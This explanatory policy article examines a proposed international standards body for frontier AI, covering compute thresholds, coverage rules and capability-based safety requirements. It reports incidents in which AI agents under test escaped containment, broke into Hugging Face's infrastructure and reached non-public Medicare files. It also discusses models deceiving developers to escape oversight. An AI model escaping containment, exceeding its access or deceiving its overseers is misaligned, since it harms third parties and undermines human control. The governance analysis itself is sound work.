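# Risk-based international standards for advanced AI: how a standards body could set their scope and monitor compliance

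## What an international standards body for advanced AI would do

An international standards body for advanced AI is a proposed organisation that would write safety requirements for the most capable AI systems, help states put those requirements into national law, and check whether states and developers comply. No such organisation exists as of December 2026. Researchers have published designs for one since 2023, borrowing from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping, nuclear energy and efforts to stop money laundering. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had asked UN member states to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

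The systems in question are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Definitions differ slightly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only models that took more computing power to train than any before them and that may endanger national security. This definition gives a regulator something to measure, but it assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that more computing power will keep producing more capable models.

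The proposals mix three legal terms that need separating. A standard is an agreed written requirement or method, such as a procedure for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack. It is not binding on its own. A regulation is a rule that a public authority issues and can enforce within its jurisdiction, and it often works by making a standard compulsory. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually applies to companies only after those states pass their own laws. According to *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, a standard can define what evidence an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) must leave behind, but governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty for failure is. An organisation that also monitors compliance would therefore do much more than an ordinary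 standards body.

### Why national rules may fall short

The first argument for international rules is that harm from advanced AI can cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in one country can use a model from another, and that the effects of an accident or deliberate misuse can also spread internationally. Its examples are systems that reinvent dangerous chemicals or write code for attacks on infrastructure. Even a state that regulated its own developers perfectly could therefore be harmed by models developed elsewhere.

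Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that one of OpenAI's agents had also got into files on the country's Medicare statistics portal that were not public, though a government review later found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update noted that both cases arose during testing, before the systems went to customers. An Australian law on AI products sold in Australia would therefore not have prevented the second case. Only rules on how a developer runs its own tests could have done so, and those rules have to apply where the developer works.

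The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face breach. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that a local failure could spread across national borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It did not predict a severe loss of human control. The incidents show that failures can spread, but not how much harm could result.

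The second argument concerns competition. If one government requires months of testing before a release and its rivals require none, its developers lose time, and investment may move elsewhere. Ho and colleagues observed that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and they expected the pressure to grow as the technology improves. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement saying that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

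This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people involved in the AI race, but it does not measure how much business a state with strict rules would lose. The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing development might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

The third argument is that differing national rules are costly for developers, who must satisfy each set separately or stay out of some markets. Ho and colleagues thought that some would stay out. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, which are inconsistent with one another and rarely tested for whether they work. One country's order can also affect users in other countries. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic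 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and because the company could not check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for all users for 18 days.

These arguments support different institutions. Ho and colleagues matched objectives to functions in a table. They judged that an organisation meant to harmonise regulation needs to set standards and support their implementation, but does not need to monitor anyone. One meant to manage geopolitical rivalry needs both monitoring and control over inputs such as advanced chips. For safe development, they listed standards and support as definite needs and monitoring as a "maybe". A government that cares only about the cost of conflicting rules therefore has no reason to accept inspectors, and it could be content with a common standard that is too weak to make anyone safer.

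### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, called their version of the body an Advanced AI Governance Organization. They concentrated on its purpose and left open whether its members would be states alone or also companies and civil society groups, and whether it would be a new organisation or an existing one with a wider remit.

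The body's first objective would be to internationalise AI regulation and make national rules consistent. It would set standards, which would save each national regulator from having to work out which safety measures are necessary, put pressure on governments that had adopted none, and make later international agreements easier to negotiate. It would also help states build regulatory regimes that meet those standards. This help matters for access to AI as well as for safety, since future rules may keep powerful AI out of countries that govern it poorly.

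The second objective, which is also the third function, is to monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues described methods that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle of the range, an organisation examines whether a state has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization all work this way, and other proposals for AI call a version of this method jurisdictional certification. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive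 monitoring.

Suppose, for example, that developers must test before release whether a model can help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. To set the standard, the body would agree on the test and the score at which further precautions are required. To support implementation, it would help a regulator draft the law and lend it people who can interpret the results. To monitor implementation, it would check later whether the regulator reads the results or only files them.

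The first of three difficulties Ho and colleagues named is speed. International standard-setting is slow and frontier AI changes quickly and unpredictably, so the organisation might have to rely on faster expert bodies. Membership makes this worse because a broad membership helps a standard last, but an urgent risk may need a small group of frontier states to act first.

An international standards body for AI can succeed only if states adopt its standards, but the states whose participation matters most also have the most to give up. Shared concern about the risks would encourage them to join, as would financial and technical assistance. Proposals also include harder incentives, such as making access to AI technology or computing resources depend on membership, or refusing AI imports from states without certification, much as countries keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification.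 Many states that are not full members of FATF follow its rules out of self-interest, which suggests that some might adopt AI standards for the same reason.

The third difficulty is scope. Billions of people already use AI, and nearly all of that use should fall outside the organisation's remit. But any line between ordinary and dangerous systems soon goes out of date, because the most advanced models of a year ago have since been surpassed and are now widely available.

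They concluded that such an organisation "may be valuable" if advanced AI poses misuse and accident risks of global scope and if the technical defences a state can build by itself are not enough. They also sketched three other institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, a Frontier AI Collaborative to develop and distribute the technology, and an AI Safety Project to bring researchers and computing power together for safety work.

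Belfield proposed a similar body, an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national regimes. The proposal's main addition is a sequence of steps for getting there, which Belfield expected to take years or decades. Government AI safety institutes would first jointly evaluate frontier models. AI summits would then develop shared safeguards, monitoring would follow, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

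### Who does what in late 2026

The scientific commission is the institution that has come closest to existing. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio chair it; Bengio also co-wrote the 2023 proposal. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns mainly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In September the panel published the brief on the Hugging Face breach, the first in a planned series on fast-moving issues. The preliminary report also calls for independent evaluation and common standards. The panel can provide neither because,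 as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* points out, its role is scientific rather than regulatory.

The same resolution established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that gives every government an equal seat. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second will take place in New York in May 2027 and will use the panel's next annual report as its evidence base. The first session showed that participants are far apart. Organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the national statements kept returning to access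 to the technology and contained very little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

Other bodies set standards for parts of the field, chiefly ISO and IEC, the two general international standards organisations, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reports of a planned body modelled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. Enforcement remains with governments. California and the European Union impose binding duties on frontier developers, while the US federal process is voluntary.

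| Function | Who performs it for AI | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | UN Scientific Panel | Any regulatory power |
| Convene states | UN Global Dialogue, once a year | A meeting that follows when a model crosses a danger threshold |
| Set standards | ISO/IEC and ITU, for parts of the field | Agreed safety requirements for frontier models |
| Support implementation | Nobody, for frontier safety standards | Experts and funds for national regulators |
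| Monitor developers | National and regional authorities, under their own laws | Recognition of one state's findings by another |
| Monitor states | Nobody | A common standard to monitor against |

The functions in the two empty rows would distinguish the proposed organisation from a committee that only publishes documents. Support for implementation is the more surprising gap, given how highly governments rank capacity-building. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Such a country could write a good standard into law but be unable to tell whether a developer had met it.

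Some governments now want the gaps filled. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the statement that Stanciuc reported. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, as well as the possible new institution. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In November, companies signed a separate appeal from Paris for independent evaluation, but it had no announced timetable or sanctions.

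### The case against a new body

One objection is that existing organisations can do the work, so there is no need to spend years founding a new one. ITU's security study group has increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at its June plenary came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, so it can claim both growing activity and broad participation. Balakrishnan himself pointed to ITU as a model for technical standards and to the IAEA as a model for verification.

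Ho and colleagues can accept most of this objection, since they never insisted that the organisation be new. They need some organisation to carry out each function, and for two of the functions none does at present. ITU can specify how an agent should prove its identity or record its actions, but it cannot make a state enforce the specification. The IAEA has experience of inspection, but in a different field. Either could take on more only if states agreed to extend its mandate, so using an existing body would be easier than creating one but would still require a political bargain.

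The more serious objection is that agreement is premature. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", and cites the head of the IEC as saying that consensus has become much harder to reach. The United States and China, which together hold 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, did not sign the September call. The science is also unsettled. The UN panel doubts whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand and plan around them, so it is risky to write today's methods into international rules. Broad testing requirements could also burden small developers and delay legitimate security research.

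The best reply is in the panel's preliminary report, which says that governments that wait for firm proof may get it only when it is too late to act. The work can also start without all 193 countries signing up. Ho and colleagues allowed for a small group to move first, but warned that such a group may find it harder to recruit other countries later. Balakrishnan suggested beginning with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, which would require states to give up very little and would remain useful even if no larger organisation followed.

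On balance, the objection is strong against inspections but weak against these first steps. It is still fairly strong against a club without the two leading AI powers, because such a club would mainly write standards for companies based outside its member states. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who think middle powers could still apply pressure by requiring testing and independent audits for entry to their combined markets. That would give developers a commercial reason to comply, though it would do less about models that fail before they go on sale, as OpenAI's agents did.

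## Which systems and developers the rules would cover

An international body would need a coverage rule, a test for whether a model, developer or activity falls under its standards, before it could apply them. The rule has to exclude most everyday uses of AI, as Ho and colleagues argued. A body that tried to govern every use would have to review translation apps and spam filters as well as models that might help someone build a weapon, and it could not function.

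A coverage rule that is too broad makes small companies pay for tests that protect nobody and takes up the body's few experts' time with harmless products, while one that is too narrow leaves dangerous models unexamined. When California recommends changes to its legal definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the rule applies, how simple the coverage test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Outside checks would matter even more to an international body, whose members may not trust each other's companies.

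### Training compute

The EU and California both start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets the EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classify it as a model with systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

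Developers can estimate the figure with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values in the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text processed during training). For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

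The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number of active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute twentyfold.

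Suppose that a model has 400 billion active parameters and that its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold but below California's, which is 10^26 operations. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

A second method multiplies the number of chips used in training by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. With the chip speed and 50 percent utilisation from one of the European Commission's examples, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the model above. This method is useful to outsiders, who may find it easier to learn how many chips a data centre holds than how many parameters a secret model has. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 percent. A model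 estimated at 3.6 × 10^25 would be above the threshold even with an error that large, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could be above or below it.

Training compute's main advantage is that developers know it early. They have to reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The test is also easy to apply, since it needs only one number and a record of how the developer reached it. Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on estimates by outside analysts when it reported that only a few models exceeded California's threshold.

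The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed threshold will leave out new models that are just as powerful but took less compute to train, while still including older, inefficient ones. This problem grows with time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed using compute only as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous, because good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance.

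A threshold based on compute alone would also cover some models that nobody considers frontier AI. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the Commission would exclude a chess program or a weather model trained with ten times as much compute, because these can do only a narrow set of tasks. California likewise covers only models designed for general use. These limits leave out specialised scientific tools, some of which are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 candidates when researchers told it to look for toxic molecules, but they deliberately left such systems out because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. This is reasonable for a country that has those laws, but an international body would need to find out which of its members have them.

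### What the compute count includes

A compute threshold is of little use until regulators agree on what counts toward it. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries a task many times and the developer's software rewards good attempts. The EU's method is more detailed. The Commission generally wants developers to include all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of compute that does and does not count.

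| Use of compute | Does it count in the EU? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that change the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes | They contribute directly to what the model can do |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model) | Yes | Discarded examples count too, because the developer needed them to select the good ones |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
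| Training older models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes | The new model contains the results |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | The exclusion applies even when the parent is the same model |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No | The exclusion applies even when the helper is the same model |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No | They add nothing to the model except through what researchers learn |

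The simple formula, 6ND, can underestimate total training compute for a model that has gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. The model may generate many attempts for each one that changes its parameters, and the formula leaves out the compute used to generate them.

The largest gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "child" model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose another company uses the 400-billion-parameter model above to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Training the child takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, since each token needs only a forward pass. The total is less than a fifth of the EU threshold, although the child may have learned much of what the parent can do. Counting the parent's training compute would close this gap, but it would also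 bring in many small models that learned only one skill, such as summarising emails. The rule would also be hard to apply, because the child's developer often does not know how much compute was used to train the parent.

Neither law counts the compute used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems when its operator lets it reason for longer, make several attempts or use software tools. Two companies could therefore get very different abilities from the same model, even though its training compute is the same. Regulators could not easily add the compute from use to the total, since it depends on what each customer does after release. These differences are a reason to test the whole system in which a model runs and to repeat the test when that system changes.

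Regulators also have to decide how to treat a company that modifies another company's model. The Commission treats the modifier as a new provider, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The relative test makes sense because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But for the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify it than the EU's threshold for a new model and still not count as a provider under this test.

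According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would instead have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model once the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25 operations, however large the original was. Both approaches could exempt a small modification that is more dangerous than a large one they cover, because removing a model's safeguards can take far less training than building its abilities did.

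### Developer size

SB 53 also has a test for company size. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Smaller developers of frontier models must still, for example, publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

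Revenue is easy to check from company accounts and shows roughly who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with wealthy investors, or a government laboratory that sells nothing, could train a model as capable as any large company's and still fall below the revenue threshold. The California Legislature accepted this risk openly, stating in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

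The figure came from political bargaining. The California State Assembly recorded that an earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and that raising it was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. SB 1047 had instead used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which would have covered even a start-up with no revenue. A cost test is more closely tied to the model, but the developer has to calculate the cost from cloud prices, which change.

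Any sharp threshold also encourages companies to stay under it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports critics' concern that developers will keep training runs just below 10^26 or structure their operations to avoid the revenue threshold. Splitting off a subsidiary would not help them much, since the law combines the revenues of companies under common control. The delay built into the revenue test is harder to avoid. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not become a large developer until the following January, and AI can change a lot in those nine months.

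An international body could use revenue to decide how much paperwork a company must file, but revenue should not determine whether a model is tested for dangerous abilities, because the harm from an attack does not depend on the developer's sales.

### Demonstrated capability

The most direct test is what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by dangerous capabilities, such as allowing a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control. Under EU law, the main test is also capability, specifically whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Meeting the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission does not treat the capability test as a fixed level, because it changes whenever the leading models improve.

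Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities until the model exists, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover models that *could* have such capabilities as well as those that do. Many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows the answer. A rule based only on capability tests would also be circular, since a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the rules require it to test its model.

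Capability testing is expensive, and its results are uncertain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and EU rules, describes automated tests followed by other evidence, such as expert attempts to make the model misbehave and costly third-party evaluations. OpenAI treats what a model does in a single round of tests as a lower bound on what it could do in real use. It also warns that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot confirm one. A coverage rule based on test scores would therefore leave out models whose testers did not try hard enough, and could include models that do well on a written test but would be of little help to an attacker.

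Capability is more useful as a correction to the compute test. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results and other technical information to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as grounds for an exemption. This is sensible, since the rules exist partly to check that safeguards work, and a developer could otherwise avoid that check by promising that they do.

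### Number of users and designation

The number of users measures how many people a failure could reach. The EU's definition of systemic risk considers a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. A company that sells access to its model can easily count its customers. Counting users works well for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or a security flaw that affects millions of people.

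Setting the rules' scope by number of users works badly for the risks that an international body would mainly exist to prevent. A popular photo editor has many users but little ability to cause a disaster, while one criminal with a very capable model could do great damage. Developers do not know how many users a model has until after release, and they may never know if they let anyone download it. A model still in testing may have no outside users.

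Designation means an authority names a particular model, whether or not it meets a numerical test. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation is the best available way to cover the distilled model in the earlier example. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

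The main difficulty with designation is the expertise it requires. Someone has to notice the model, obtain enough information to judge it and defend the decision. Developers also cannot predict the outcome before training. An international body would face political trouble too, because a state whose leading company faced designation could see it as an attack on its industry. Clear criteria and a scientific panel that makes the first recommendation would reduce this problem without removing it. California considered giving its attorney general power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power, according to the Assembly's analysis. The state's Department of Technology now makes annual recommendations instead.

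### Training, internal use and release

A rule can cover the right model but apply too late. Product law usually takes effect when a company puts something on sale, and the EU's rules mostly do the same. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

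OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A rule that applied only from release would have placed no duty on OpenAI to contain the test, and a safety check just before release would have come after the damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California could carry out SB 53, lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the once-hypothetical risks that are now documented.

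EU law covers some models that their developers have not released. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its first large training run, and that later versions from the same developer are still the same model. So if an earlier version is already on the market, the developer must keep managing risk while it tests a new one. Internal use also counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But a model that a developer trains from scratch and uses only for its own research can still fall outside the rules.

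California's rules apply at an earlier stage, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and must send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. If an intrusion injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage, it would count as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its own developer to escape controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion like the Hugging Face break-in might therefore not require a report, even if it involved a covered developer and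 a covered model.

Companies read these duties narrowly. OpenAI's framework, for example, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, but the company can change it whenever it likes.

Developers run many experiments, most of which come to nothing. If the rules covered everything from the first day of training and a regulator had to approve each experiment, research would slow and the regulator would learn a great deal about unreleased products. California tries to limit that disclosure by restricting access to internal-use reports to officials who need them. A rule could limit the delay by applying only to risky activities at covered developers, such as tests that give agents hacking tools or a possible route to the internet.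 Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI's test without requiring permission for ordinary experiments.

### Open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, lets anyone download, run and change the model. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some duties, including technical documentation and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. It does so because open models help research and already make a lot of information public. To qualify, the developer must not charge for the model, and the licence must allow everyone to use, change and share it, which rules out research-only licences. Developers may still add proportionate safety restrictions.

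The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, and an international body should keep this limit. A company that offers a model through its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards or switch the model off, but it loses these options once other people have copies. Anderljung and colleagues considered rapid spread a regulatory problem in its own right because it lets people get around safeguards. The important checks on open-weight models therefore have to come before publication, and testers need to consider what a hostile user could do by modifying the model.

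Most open models are well behind the frontier, and strict rules for all of them would fall mainly on universities and small companies. The authority therefore need not set a lower compute threshold for open models, but it should be able to designate one below the threshold before publication if tests show a serious danger. California's rules can also cover publication, because they define deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify.

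### A workable combination

Training compute is the best initial test of which models the rules cover, because developers can apply it before training and it excludes most AI systems. Capability tests can then exempt models that turn out to be behind the frontier, and designation can add dangerous models that used little compute. A revenue threshold can reduce paperwork for small companies. The rules should apply from the start of training and cover risky internal use, and open-weight models should be examined before their weights are published.

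The body would also have to choose a single threshold, at least for registration. The developer in the worked example has to notify the EU authorities about its model, but the model does not count as a frontier model under California law. If the body chose 10^25, its members would see more models and need more staff to assess them. If it chose 10^26, its small team could concentrate on fewer developers but would depend more on designation to find the rest. The lower threshold is the safer choice for registration, which costs a developer little, and the body could keep expensive tests for models that are larger or show worrying abilities.

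## How a risk becomes a requirement

Once a model falls under the coverage rule, the standards must specify its developer's duties. In a risk-based system, these duties grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm the model could cause. A developer whose model can do little damage might only have to keep records and repeat a few tests. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, its developer would have to restrict who uses it, protect it from theft and perhaps withhold it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the assessed risk should determine whether a developer releases a model freely, releases it with safeguards or does not release it at all. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its own rules address risks in proportion to their severity.

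Hardly anyone disputes the principle of proportionality, but an inspector cannot check whether a company has been "proportionate". The standards body would have to turn each risk into a requirement that two inspectors would interpret the same way. This takes several steps, and a developer and a regulator can disagree at each one.

### The chain from harm to safeguard

An attack could shut down the computers of a group of hospitals. To turn that risk into a requirement, someone first has to name the harm and decide how large it must be before special rules apply. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

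The next step is a threat model, a description of how the harm could come about. Suppose a criminal gang buys a stolen password and gets into the hospitals' network, but none of its members knows how to take over the rest of it. A capable model could supply the missing expertise, so the ability that signals this risk is carrying out a long intrusion without expert help. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses much the same method to choose abilities. It traces the main paths to severe harm and defines each "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

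A capability threshold then sets the level of ability that is too high, for example completing such an intrusion in half of all attempts, and a capability evaluation tests whether the model reaches it. Because models improve between tests, Google also sets "alert thresholds", which signal that a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment.

Safeguards become compulsory once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls this an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain ability, then the company must introduce stricter protections. For the hospital attack, these could include software that blocks requests for help with intrusions, identity checks for security professionals with good reasons to ask, and strong protection of the model's weights, since a stolen copy would run without the other two safeguards.

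Finally, someone must judge the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests may still fail against attackers who try a thousand times. Developers increasingly make this judgement through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument fails, they can add safeguards and try again, limit the release or cancel it.

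A developer can act before it has a clear test result. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had decided to put stronger protections on its next model before it knew whether the model needed them. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice in getting them right.

### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on risk

The body could instead set a limit on the expected harm itself, such as a maximum number of additional deaths per year. A risk threshold of this kind is closer to what governments care about, and it would give developers credit for good safeguards. The trouble is that someone has to estimate the number. For a biological attack, a simple version of the calculation is:

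added deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack each year, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 20 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Developers can study the change in the chance of success by testing the model, but the number of attempts and the number of deaths depend on the outside world. If each of those two could be ten times lower or higher, the estimate could be anywhere from 4 to 40,000. A developer could defend almost any release by picking favourable guesses, and an inspector could not prove the guesses wrong.

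Most current frameworks use capability thresholds, mainly because a developer can measure an ability before release and another tester can repeat the measurement. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that most of these policies describe levels of ability that would pose severe risk without new safeguards.

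A capability threshold still depends on an estimate of risk, because whoever sets it must believe that harm becomes too likely above it. For example, a model reaches Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when it helps poorly or moderately resourced attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A laboratory test cannot show this by itself, because someone also has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do.

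An international body could make that estimate once for each threat, publish its assumptions and translate the result into a threshold score on a test. Developers would then only have to show how their models score relative to the threshold. States could argue about the number of likely attackers when the body sets or revises the threshold, which is better than repeating the argument before every release.

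### How the present frameworks define the same risk

The three companies all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but they describe different attackers and compare the model's help with different baselines. The table uses the current versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Google's framework.

| Level | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Baseline for comparison |
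|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023, as an example |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
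| OpenAI, tier 3 | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a regulated or new one | None stated |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

These differences could change how a real model is classified. A model that helps experienced scientists with little money produce a known pathogen, but is too technical for beginners, could reach Google's level, because Google considers the attackers' resources. The same model could stay below OpenAI's second tier, which is about novices, and its third, which requires a new threat or a model that works without people. A common standard would have to specify which types of attackers it covers.

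The standard would also need a single baseline. If developers compared each new model with the previous year's models, each might add only a little help, and the combined increase could pass the threshold without any one model crossing it. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed baseline year, 2021. But a fixed year gets harder to use over time, because testers have to recreate what a person could do with the tools of that year.

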